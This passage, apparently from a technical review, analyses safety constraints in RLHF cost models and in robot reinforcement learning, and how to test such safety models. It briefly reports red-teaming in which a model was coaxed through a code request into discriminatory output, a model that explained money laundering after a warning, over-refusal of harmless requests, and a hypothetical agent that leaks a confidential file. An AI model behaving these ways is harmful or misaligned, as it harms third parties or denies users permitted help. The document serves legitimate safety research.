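But the figures do not measure shift alone, mainly because the researchers trained a new cost model in each round. The percentages therefore compare three models, apparently on three test sets. From the second round, the data also included red-team prompts selected because the previous model had failed on them, and the researchers began to penalise large scores when training the cost model. A different mix of safe and unsafe replies can also change a classifier's accuracy by itself. A direct test would keep the first cost model fixed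 and have people label the second policy's replies to the original prompts. The cost models' accuracy at ranking pairs hardly changed over the rounds (74.47%, 76.07% and 74.17%).

Dai and colleagues also compared the changing λ with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight close to the value λ converges to should do about as well. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from changing λ during training, or the tested weights may not have been close enough to that value.

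### Comparisons, labels and trigger words

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. Five replies to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of replies. Suppose a very safe reply scores −0.9, and a second safe reply is judged more harmful in every comparison with it. The comparisons push the second reply's score up while its label pushes it down. With two comparisons for each label, the score settles at about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

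This calculation counts each reply's label once. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair contributes one comparison and two label terms, so five replies give ten comparisons and twenty label terms. With these weights, the second reply's score settles at C = −0.45, where σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C). The comparisons still pull the score towards zero and reduce the margin for error, but in this example they cannot make a safe reply count as unsafe.

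Another of Pandit and colleagues' examples has a sign mismatch. The safe reply is placed where the more harmful one belongs in Safe RLHF's formula, so a correctly scored pair gets a large loss. Swapping the two replies reduces the comparison term from about 3.55 to 0.03.

Pandit and colleagues also argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words rather than meaning. It scored a reply telling a novelist that a character cannot realistically pick a lock without a lockpick at 0.80, and an explanation of how forensic investigators detect poison at 0.60. Their own cost model scored both replies at 0.05 or below. These examples suggest that the words caused the high scores, but showing this would require changing the words while keeping the meaning the same.

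In a larger test on 1,000 replies from Safe RLHF's test data, the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe replies but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was about 58%, compared with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project to evaluate a different language model, and the cost model rated 96% of the replies harmless, so it evidently does not flag nearly everything in every setting.

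Pandit and colleagues' result could have come from a wrong threshold, a wrong text format or a different version of the cost model. One test would be to check whether unsafe replies still scored higher than safe ones. If they did, most of the error would come from where the threshold was set, and the cost model might not need retraining.

### A fixed penalty and a classifier

Pandit and colleagues consider a changing λ unstable and object that it controls only average cost. Their method, CS-RLHF, instead maximises

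J_R − λ max(0, J_C),

where J_R is the average reward, J_C is the average cost above the limit, and λ stays fixed at 20. Their cost model is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, with outputs between 0 and 1.

They prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε if rewards are never negative and λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. With λ = 20 and R = 10, the guarantee allows an excess of up to 0.5, which is half the range of the cost. The guarantee applies to the learned cost rather than actual harm, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint, too, applies only on average.

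Their experiment on λ does not isolate the effect of instability either. When λ varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the replies to *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise harmful requests, were within the cost limit. When λ was fixed at 30, all replies were within the limit, but their reward fell sharply. The fixed value was at least three times as large, so the difference could come from the size of λ rather than from keeping it constant.

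A more informative experiment combined each cost model with each training objective. The table gives the share of replies that human evaluators judged safe and, in brackets, the share they judged both safe and helpful. JailbreakBench is a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Cost model | Training objective | Curated prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing λ | 64.0% (59.2%) | 57.0% (47.0%) |
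| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% (63.0%) | 67.5% (62.5%) |
| CS-RLHF | Changing λ | 75.3% (65.6%) | 71.0% (64.5%) |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% (90.3%) | 91.5% (85.5%) |

WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, rated the JailbreakBench replies, and its figures were within four percentage points of the human ones. With 200 prompts, results near 60% have a sampling error of about seven points either way, so the gain from making both changes is much more certain than the gain from either change alone.

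The combination improved safety by more than the sum of the two separate gains, possibly in part because the two cost models use different scales. The changing λ rises in proportion to the excess cost. A cost between 0 and 1 can exceed a limit of 0.5 by at most 0.5, while Safe RLHF's unbounded scores can exceed their limit by several units. If the researchers kept the same step size, λ may have risen too slowly with the new cost model.

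Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost, and training improved harmlessness much less than it did with their combined loss. Their test is not comparable with the CS-RLHF test, although the results appear to contradict each other. Dai and colleagues built their cost model on LLaMA-7B, which had no safety training. Pandit and colleagues used a chat version of LLaMA-2 that already had some, and trained it further on 2,500 curated examples. They also used different prompts, a different scale for the cost and human judges instead of GPT-4.

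Pandit and colleagues also defined harm differently, labelling a reply unsafe if it contained information that someone could misuse, whatever the user's apparent intention. One reply they labelled unsafe suggested how characters in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance. A cost model trained on these labels learns a different rule from one trained on Safe RLHF's categories.

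The test by Dai and colleagues is better evidence than the CS-RLHF results on whether comparisons help, because it changed mainly the cost signal. A classifier only has to separate safe replies from harmful ones, so its scores may contain little information about which of two harmful replies is worse. The policy needs that information to improve gradually. The CS-RLHF results better support careful data selection and a safety-trained starting model. Learning from comparisons also did no obvious harm to SACPO, a 2024 method. When Pandit and colleagues tested both methods on 1,172 prompts, SACPO gave 922 safe replies and CS-RLHF gave 919.

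### Average cost and individual replies

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero, but replaced this requirement with a limit on the average cost. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain that the problem is hard to solve with neural networks under the original requirement because it covers every possible reply. Safe replies have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. If nine replies score −4 and one scores 6, the average is −3, which meets Safe RLHF's stricter limit on the average although one reply in ten is clearly harmful.

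Du and colleagues keep the average limit but do without a separate cost model. They use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons directly. For a fixed λ, the best policy π satisfies

r − λc = β log(π/π_ref) + a constant for each prompt,

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. The difference in cost between two replies to the same prompt is therefore

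(difference in reward − β × difference in log(π/π_ref)) / λ.

A first round of DPO on helpfulness comparisons provides the difference in reward. The formula then makes it possible to train the policy directly on harm comparisons. This saves memory because the method trains two models instead of three, but it leaves no separate cost model to test in advance. Dividing by λ also magnifies errors. At λ = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the reward difference becomes an error of 2 in the cost difference.

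Hounie and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and constrain each training example separately. The model must refuse each unsafe prompt with a probability above one threshold, and each safe prompt with a probability below another. Among the models that satisfy these constraints, the method looks for the one closest to a helpful reference model. It uses an augmented Lagrangian in which each example has its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates that example's constraint.

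In Hounie and colleagues' safety experiment, the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with individual constraints, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The individually constrained model also stayed closest to the helpful reference model. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, tightening the average constraint mostly improved examples that were already satisfactory and did not remove the largest violations.

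Individual constraints are vulnerable to bad labels. If the data wrongly mark a harmless prompt as unsafe, its multiplier can keep growing until the model refuses that prompt. Hounie and colleagues therefore developed a version that relaxes a constraint by an amount u, with a penalty of βu² (this β is separate from the weight in DPO). At the optimum, an example's multiplier equals 2βu. With β = 10 and a relaxation of 0.1, the multiplier would be 2 and would grow no further. The relaxed models were less safe. With β = 10, the cost model rated 60% of their replies harmless, compared with 96% for the strict version.

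These results do not show that individual limits would work with a learned cost in reinforcement learning. Hounie and colleagues constrained the probability of refusing and used a learned cost model only for evaluation. They also tied their multipliers to fixed training examples, but a reinforcement learner generates new replies in every round, so it would need a multiplier for each prompt or a multiplier network like ALaM's.

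### Confidence limits and λ at inference time

An intermediate option is to limit the average cost but require a high-confidence guarantee that the policy meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method, HC-RLHF, that does this. The paper also mentions RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs as well as their mean.

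If costs lie between 0 and 1 and a designer tests 1,000 independent replies, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 95% confidence that the true average cost is at most 0.039 above the measured average. To show with that confidence that the true average is within a limit of 0.10, the designer would need a measured average of about 0.061 or lower. This margin accounts for the limited number of replies but not for errors in the cost model, and it holds only for prompts like those in the test.

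Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply the constraint when it answers. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), scores replies by r − λc and uses a binary search on a small set of prompts to find a suitable λ. The search works because raising λ never raises the expected cost of the ideal policy for this score. In LARA's simplest use, the language model generates several replies to each new prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Because the policy is not updated, there is no feedback loop to make λ oscillate, as there is during training. However, the selection still favours replies whose harm the cost model has missed.

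Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give a helpful but harmful reply, with reward 2 and cost 1, or a refusal, with reward 0 and cost −1. With β = 1, the ideal policy chooses the harmful reply with probability σ(2 − 2λ). An average cost of −0.5 requires this probability to be 25%, so λ must be about 1.55. If harmful replies to later prompts have reward 4, the ideal policy with the same λ chooses them 71% of the time, and the average cost rises to 0.42.

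Chittepu and colleagues found that LARA improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and that choosing among complete replies worked best. The results approached those of methods that retrain the language model. They warn that LARA is sensitive to differences between the prompts used for calibration and those in real use.

### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal*, the refusal of safe requests, can come from errors in the cost model or from the constraint itself. Suppose a useful, harmless reply has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. With λ = 2, the useful reply scores 3 + 2 = 5 and the refusal scores 0 + 8 = 8. Training favors the refusal although both replies are safe, because the Lagrangian keeps rewarding lower costs even below zero. If the cost model also reacted to a trigger word and gave the useful reply a cost of 1,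 that reply's score would fall to 1 and training would favor the refusal even more.

Pandit and colleagues tested for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words. Human evaluators judged that the CS-RLHF model responded correctly to 225 of the safe prompts and 191 of the harmful ones. The Safe RLHF model did almost as well, with 221 and 179.

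The same experiment shows a much larger difference between the cost models. On the CS-RLHF model's replies, the CS-RLHF cost model gave 241 and 193 correct results, compared with 86 and 51 for Safe RLHF's. But the scoring seems to count a result as correct whenever the cost model rates the reply safe, including when the reply refuses a harmful prompt. If so, a cost model that rated everything safe would get a perfect score, so the test is better at detecting excessive caution than missed harm.

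Hounie and colleagues address over-refusal with a method that limits the probability of refusing each safe training prompt. Their model refused every unsafe prompt in a held-out test, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, fell by 5%. Average constraints and competing methods reduced the win rate by 9% at the same refusal rate. A general test of helpfulness may still miss refusals on particular subjects, such as medicine or computer security, if it contains few prompts about them.

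### Text in the wrong format

Cost models can also give wrong scores when text is in an unfamiliar format. Chat systems wrap each message in a *template*, with markers that show who is speaking and where the message ends. Cost models usually score the text at the last token. If a designer uses another system's template or leaves out the final marker, the cost model scores an input unlike its training data. The wording of the reply is unchanged, so a person checking it would not notice the error.

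A length limit can cause a more obvious error. Dai and colleagues limited the reward model, the cost model and the language model to 512 tokens, so the lengths matched during training. If a designer reuses the cost model with a 150-token prompt and a 500-token reply, and the software cuts the text at 512 tokens, the cost model receives only the first 362 tokens of the reply.

Cutting off the end of a response may remove the harmful part. In one of Pandit and colleagues' tests, a model trained with Safe RLHF first warned that money laundering was illegal and then explained how to do it. A cost model that received only the opening would have scored what looked like a refusal. Cutting from the beginning of the text instead would keep the instructions but could remove the user's question, and an answer such as "yes, take both together" is impossible to judge without the question.

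Some methods score unfinished replies by estimating the reward or cost after each possible next token, then use those estimates to steer the rest of the reply. Chittepu and colleagues note that LARA's mathematical interpretation then no longer holds exactly, because the right token depends on every way the reply could continue. A cost model trained on complete replies may also be unreliable on fragments, since "The easiest way to" can begin a recipe or instructions for a crime.

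The format of a request can also affect how the policy responds. During red-teaming, Dai and colleagues found that their first model would not judge officials by race when asked directly, but they could get it to write a Python program that did. A cost model trained mostly on ordinary prose might miss the same harm in code.

Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges, so its cost model was not trained on harm that develops over a conversation. Pandit and colleagues tested five conversations in which a user gradually moved towards a harmful request. The CS-RLHF model failed in two and the Safe RLHF model in three, a difference far too small to show which is safer.

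Long transcripts from agents that use tools would be a harder test. An agent might open a confidential file at step 3 and send its contents to a stranger at step 40. A cost model given only the last message might receive just "upload complete", and one given only the first 512 tokens might receive the step where the file is opened but not the upload. Even with the entire transcript, a cost model could assign a high cost because of alarming words on a web page the agent had read, or miss harm that depends on two distant steps.

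The tool-use experiment by Hounie and colleagues used a much shorter task. For each query, the model had to answer directly, ask a follow-up question, call a tool or report that the necessary tool was missing. The average violation among the worst 5% of cases was 9.4 with individual constraints and 18 with an average constraint. The constraints applied to the probabilities of the four choices, so the experiment did not test a learned cost model or a sequence of actions.

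## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots test a safety model under friction, sensor noise and motor delays that a simulator may leave out. Researchers have published few of these trials, and most use a single robot and a task the researchers chose themselves.

### Learning without touching the obstacles

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) used a surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Its arms are delicate and expensive, and the cables that move them make them somewhat imprecise. The robot had to bring the tip of one arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Its policy received only images from an overhead camera.

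The method trains a task policy to earn reward and a separate recovery policy to reduce risk. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation, as SQRL's critic does. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Before the robot began its task, the researchers steered it from random positions towards the nearest obstacle. They trained the critic and the recovery policy on the resulting 6,000 steps, 649 of which included a violation. The robot therefore still had to hit obstacles, but mostly in a controlled way.

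On this robot, the critic's discount factor was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. An action that makes a collision certain five steps later has a value of 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, just above the threshold. If the collision is six steps away, the value is 0.028 and the action is allowed. Five steps may be enough for an arm that moves in small increments, but a machine with more momentum would probably need a longer warning.

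Thananjeyan and colleagues trained three methods on the robot, three times each: Recovery RL, an unconstrained SAC agent, and a SAC agent that used the same kind of critic as Recovery RL with a Lagrange multiplier. They scored each method by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method. A threefold difference can come from successes alone, since an agent with 59 successes and one violation scores 30, and one with 19 successes and one violation scores 10. In separate plots of the two counts, Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations. It also did better on a second task, in which the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone.

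The ranking agrees with the simulations, where Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. But the simulations included five other safe learning methods and ten runs of each, while the physical trials included only one of the five.

The failures on the robot also differed from those in simulation. In three of the simulated tasks (two mazes and a block-lifting task), 58% to 98% of violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation, in some cases perhaps because it took over too late. On the surgical robot, no violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic must have rated the preceding actions as safe enough. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor in environments where recovery is hard to learn, but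 on this robot it would not have called one when the violations occurred.

### A filter trained in an inaccurate simulator

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested a safety filter on a soft silicone limb. Four metal coils bend the limb when an electric current heats them. The coils cool only passively, so a controller cannot undo a bend quickly. The researchers trained a simulator on recordings of the limb's random movements, but its predictions were typically off by about 15°, half the 30° that the limb was allowed to bend from straight.

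The filter's critic is meant to give positive values to states from which the robot can stay safe and negative values to states from which a violation is unavoidable. The filter accepts an action if the critic's value for it is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. The penalty for a violation at step t is 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), so that discounting doesn't make later violations count less. The penalty is always 1/(1 − γ) when discounted to the start of the episode.

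If the critic's values were exact, the correct threshold would be zero. Sue and colleagues had to raise it to 90 on the limb, which made the filter very conservative. They attribute the higher threshold to the inaccurate simulator, but errors in the critic may also have contributed. The threshold also needed tuning for a simulated car, which involved no transfer to hardware, and the researchers chose a value of about 67. At that setting, the car had no violations, but its average return was 7, compared with 46 for an unfiltered policy that was almost never safe.

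The hardware trial used a fixed 33-second sequence of commands instead of a learned task policy. With the filter on, the limb stayed within its limit. The researchers do not state how many times they repeated the sequence. They compared the filter with other safe learning methods only in simulation. They also seem to have adjusted the threshold on the same limb, so the trial shows that a workable threshold existed but does not show that they could have found it before the limb moved.

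### Playing against a person

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a policy inside a learned filter and kept the same filter on the physical robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2. The robot played a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it until time runs out. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. All training for their method, S2C (Safety to Competence), took place in simulation. They first trained the filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, and then trained the task policy with the filter in place.

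In the hardware trials, S2C and four methods without a filter each played a human for ten rounds in each role. The table also gives each method's safe rate in simulated games against other trained policies.

| Method | Safe rounds attacking; defending | Successful attacks; defences | Safe rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 8; 9 | 7; 7 | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 6; 8 | 5; 6 | 69.7% |
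| Penalty in the reward | 3; 5 | 3; 4 | 68.9% |
| CPO | 0; 10 | 0; 0 | 46.9% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2; 6 | 2; 1 | 67.6% |

S2C was safe in 17 of 20 rounds, and the method that ended training episodes at violations was safe in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that S2C is safer than the penalty and Lagrangian methods, which were each safe in only 8 rounds. A safe rate means little by itself. CPO had ten safe rounds as a defender, but the robot wandered passively across the field and never stopped the human from scoring.

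The hardware trials do not show whether training inside the filter helped, because none of the other robots had a filter. Wu and colleagues tested this only in simulation, by adding the finished filter to the other four policies. With the filter, those policies had safe rates of 69% to 77% in this game, still below S2C's 88%. The policy trained with early endings became no safer, and its win rate fell from 68% to 46%. Performance had also dropped in drone simulations when a model-based filter was added only after training.

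The human moved faster against S2C than against the other methods. When the robot attacked, the human's average peak speed was 2.1 metres per second against S2C and 0.7 against the Lagrangian method. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that S2C coped with a more demanding opponent. They may be right, but a round that ends early because the robot falls also gives the human less time to reach a high speed. The test was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the robot did not have to find the human with its own sensors. Trackers on both players and two base stations beside the field supplied the players' positions.

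### What the simulator leaves out

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, lists sensor noise, contact physics, actuator limits and variation between objects as reasons a safety claim from simulation may fail on hardware. A robot arm may put a cup in the right place but press on it too hard. A filter may detect the danger but intervene too late. The filter's margin has to cover this delay, as it does with outdated lidar scans. For example, a car travelling at 2 metres per second moves 20 centimetres during a 0.1-second delay in braking.

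Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, isolate the effect of slow actuators in simulation. They trained a drone's policy on a simplified model, in which the drone tilts instantly to any commanded angle, then ran it on a fuller model, in which a low-level controller has to tilt the drone. The goal lay exactly on the edge of the permitted area, so any sideways overshoot took the drone outside it.

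The researchers tested different controller settings, each from 100 starting conditions. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped. At the worst setting, swings in the drone's tilt took about 2.5 seconds to shrink to 37% of their size, whereas at the best setting an error shrank that much in about 0.2 seconds. The policy and the cost were the same in every test, so the difference in violations came entirely from how well the drone followed its commands.

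Rabiei and colleagues also prove that the probability of staying safe throughout an episode is at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here δ is the failure probability allowed in the simplified model, e₀ is the initial tilt error and α is the share of an error that remains after one step. D limits the total expected change in the commanded tilt, β measures how much error those changes cause, and L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's movement. With δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0 and βD = 0.2, the guaranteed probability is 93.5% if α is 0.5 and 77.5% if α is 0.9. A policy that changes its commands less abruptly also has a higher guaranteed probability.

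This proof requires the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to be at most 0.025, but the training rule does not enforce that condition. The rule divides the discounted number of unsafe steps by the length of the episode before comparing it with 0.025. Episodes of 200 steps could therefore average five unsafe steps each and still meet the limit. This is another case of a budget and a cost in different units. The drone's good record with a fast controller is an experimental result that the theorem does not explain.

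A common way to prepare for unknown physics is *domain randomisation*, which trains a policy in many versions of a simulator with different friction, masses or motor strengths. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging over these versions can underestimate the real cost. If a policy has a cost of 10 in nine versions and 100 in the tenth, its average cost is 19, which is within a budget of 25. If real conditions match the tenth version, the robot's cost will be four times the budget.

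As and colleagues run each action through several versions of the simulator and add a penalty to the cost when the predicted next states differ. The policy then avoids situations where small differences in physics matter, such as a fast turn that some versions predict will end in a fall. They report that the resulting policies met their safety constraints on two types of physical robot without further training. However, if every version leaves out the same effect, such as the slack in a cable, the predictions may be wrong but still agree, which would keep the penalty close to zero.

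### Comparing failure rates

Averaged over both roles, S2C's safe rate was 85% on hardware, close to its 88% in simulation. Early termination had a safe rate of 70% in both settings. The safe rate of the penalty and Lagrangian methods fell from almost 70% in simulation to 40% on hardware. The human opponent in the hardware games may have caused part of this drop, since the simulated games were against trained policies.

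*MANIGUARD* (2026) matched simulated and physical conditions more closely by testing three policies on a Franka robot arm in the same scenes in simulation and on the real machine, with 30 trials for each of 12 combinations of policy and condition. The policies came from supervised fine-tuning rather than constrained reinforcement learning, so the results concern the simulator more than any safety model. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for success without a violation and only 0.09 for the violation rate.

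Some of that mismatch may be noise. With 30 trials and a true violation rate of 20%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which can hide real differences between policies. But task success rates in simulation and on the real arm agreed well with the same number of trials. The kinds of failure also matched. One policy opened a drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on the real arm. A simulator may therefore be useful for finding out how a robot fails even when it cannot predict how often the robot will fail.

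*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a navigation policy transferred successfully from simulation to a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal. The policy was trained with a cost critic that predicts the whole distribution of costs, so that the constraint could cover the worst episodes. In simulation, it had a success rate of 98.3% and a "safety rate" of 99.1%. The safety rate is the share of tested states in which the policy's possible actions stay within safety margins despite a limited amount of sensor noise. It does not count collisions. A SAC agent with a Lagrange multiplier had a safety rate of 94.3% in simulation even though it collided in 36% of its runs, so a high safety rate gives little indication of how often a robot will collide.

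Even a direct count of collisions depends on how the researchers detect them. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise contact from the surgical robot's own readings. If the network missed a light touch, that touch would be absent from the critic's training data and probably from the count of violations.

Stopping a robot to prevent damage can hide failures. If a robot collides in two of 20 runs and a supervisor stops three others just before contact, the collision rate is 10%, but it could have been 25% without the supervisor. Some stops may be unnecessary, so counting them all as failures could overstate the danger. The papers on the surgical robot, the soft limb and the four-legged robot do not report how often anyone intervened. Stops, like time limits, can also distort the critic's estimates if the learner records them as true endings.

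## Testing the safety model before it is connected

A robot may collide because of its safety model, its policy or a slow motor, and a count of collisions doesn't show which caused them. A team can test the safety model alone by giving it recorded or simulated cases with known outcomes and comparing its predictions with those outcomes. The cases should go through the code that will prepare the model's inputs in use, including any scaling, unit conversion or text template. Otherwise the tests cannot reveal an interface mismatch.

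### Missed dangers and false alarms

A safety filter compares a risk estimate with a threshold, so the team should first test the model at the threshold the filter will use. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe cases that it passes. Suppose both are 95%, and 1% of cases are unsafe. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are unsafe and the model flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe cases, or 495. Of the 590 cases it flags, only 95 (about 16%) are unsafe.

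If the test set had equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, 95% of the same model's alarms would be real. A team that balances its test data therefore has to recalculate this percentage using the share of unsafe cases it expects in use. For half the alarms in use to be real at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99%.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm blocks the action, this model would block about 50 safe actions in a 1,000-step episode and miss a dangerous one about every second episode. If an alarm only sends a chatbot's reply to a human reviewer, reading six replies to find a harmful one may be worthwhile.

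Testing the model on recorded cases quickly exposes a reversed sign or a badly scaled input, because the model then misses nearly every danger or flags nearly everything. However, the test counts a brush with a hazard and a serious crash equally, and it needs many cases. If the model flags 95 of 100 unsafe cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, and finding those 100 cases may require 10,000 recordings.

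### Calibration and realised cost

A model that predicts probabilities is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it predicts. Of the actions it gives a 10% risk of failure, about 10% should end in failure. To check this, the team groups cases by predicted risk and counts the failures in each group. Checking low risks takes a lot of data. A group of 200 cases with a predicted risk of 1% should contain about two failures, but if the true risk were 2%, the group would still contain two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time.

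To test a critic that predicts total cost, the team runs the policy many times and compares the average cost with the prediction. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* does this with 1,000 episodes. The runs must use the same discount factor and time limit that the critic was trained with. If the measured cost is ten times the prediction in every group, the cause is more likely a difference in units than a poor network.

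An overall average can hide serious errors. Suppose the car spends 90% of its time on the open floor, where the critic overestimates cost by 2, and the other 10% near hazards, where it underestimates cost by 18. The critic's average error is zero, so the team should compare predicted and actual costs separately for each region, and for high and low speeds.

The test should also compare predicted and realised costs at each level of *predicted* cost, because grouping by realised cost makes even a perfect critic look biased. If a state leads to a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the correct prediction is 5, but that prediction looks 5 too low in every run where the cost was 10.

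A well-calibrated model may still fail to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. If 1% of actions are unsafe, a model that assigns every action a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter. A calibration test also covers only the policy that produced the runs, and the critic may be much less accurate for the next policy.

### Data from other policies

Holding out whole trajectories for testing is better than holding out a random part of the data, as teams often do. With a random split, one second of a drive can be in the training set and the next in the test set, and the test then measures little more than memorization. Holding out every trajectory from certain policies is better still. These could include early and late versions of the agent, a reckless driver and a very cautious one.

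Tests should also vary the physical conditions. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* drew the settings for gravity, friction and three other properties from 0.3 to 1.7 during training. For testing, it drew them from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. The paper tested complete agents with a shield, but the same design could be used to measure a safety model's prediction errors. The paper also warns of "false confidence" if people rely on a probabilistic guarantee outside its assumptions, and recommends stress tests with rare events and adversarial settings.

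Even varied data may not contain the cases that a learner will seek out, so the team searches for them directly with a small optimisation test. The team generates many actions or short plans, picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, and measures its true cost in the simulator, then repeats this with more and more candidates. Suppose every candidate truly costs 10 and the critic's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest prediction is then about 7 with 10 candidates and about 5 with 100. A gap between predicted and true cost that widens with the number of candidates suggests that optimisation will exploit the critic's errors.

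A stricter test trains a small policy for a short time against the frozen safety model, using both reward and predicted cost. This can find errors that the policy can exploit for reward, such as a short route through a hazard that the model rates as safe. Lukas's results on error-regret mismatch explain why misrating such a route can have almost no effect on average test error. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a larger policy with more training may find errors that the small one missed.

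### Maps of predicted cost

To check a model for a robot that moves around a room, the team can place the robot at each point of a grid, keep its speed and direction fixed, and plot the predicted cost. Hazards should appear in the right places, and the dangerous area in front of them should grow with speed. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) plots the safe positions of a car on a race track in this way for several speeds. The car can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, so it needs about 1.1 metres to slow from its top speed of 1.5 metres per second to its minimum of 0.1. From 0.5 metres per second, it needs only 12 centimetres. If a critic's maps look the same at both speeds, the critic has probably learned where the hazards are but not how the car moves.

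The team can then check the gradient. Predicted cost should fall most steeply in the direction away from a hazard. Because the policy chooses actions rather than positions, the team should also run the simulator twice from the same state, with slightly different actions, and compare the true costs with the predicted ones. If braking a little harder lowers the true cost but raises the predicted cost, the critic will wrongly push the policy to brake less.

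In the cost maps that Bethell and colleagues compared, the conservative critic had good contrast but the most blurred hazard edges and the worst gradients, so a team should measure all three. Each map varies only two quantities, so an error that occurs only at a certain combination of speed, direction and load is easy to miss. People can also check only the hazards they know about.

### Conformal prediction

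Conformal prediction, which sets a margin from a model's past errors, can also serve as a test. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, applied it to a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. Ten numbers described the state. The safety model predicted a safety value, which was positive if a learned backup policy could keep the car safe.

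Tabbara and colleagues took 10,000 states, each from a different trajectory, because states from the same trajectory are closely related. From each, they ran the backup policy for up to 200 steps and calculated the safety value V* that it actually achieved. The error of a prediction V was

max(0, V − V*),

so only excessive optimism counted. For an accepted error rate of 6%, the margin is the 9,401st smallest of the 10,000 errors. The prediction minus this margin is then a lower bound on the true value for at least 94% of new states, on average over possible calibration sets. With 10,000 states, the coverage for one particular set should be within about half a percentage point of 94%. With only 100, it could easily be 90%.

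The researchers trained five safety models that differed only in their random starting weights, then used each as a filter in 50 drives. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of drives.

| Safety model | Margin | Drives with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |

The larger a model's margin, the more violations it had. The four best models differ by only one to three drives, but model 2 is clearly worse. A team could therefore have used the margin to identify model 2 as a problem before running any filtered drives.

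Adding the margin did not make model 2 safe. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its large margin made the filter intervene too early, in states where the backup policy had little training. The same poor training could have produced both the large errors and a weak backup policy. The guarantee requires new states to be exchangeable with the calibration states, but the filter changed which states the car reached. Lowering the accepted error rate did not steadily reduce violations, although 50 drives per setting may be too few to show a trend.

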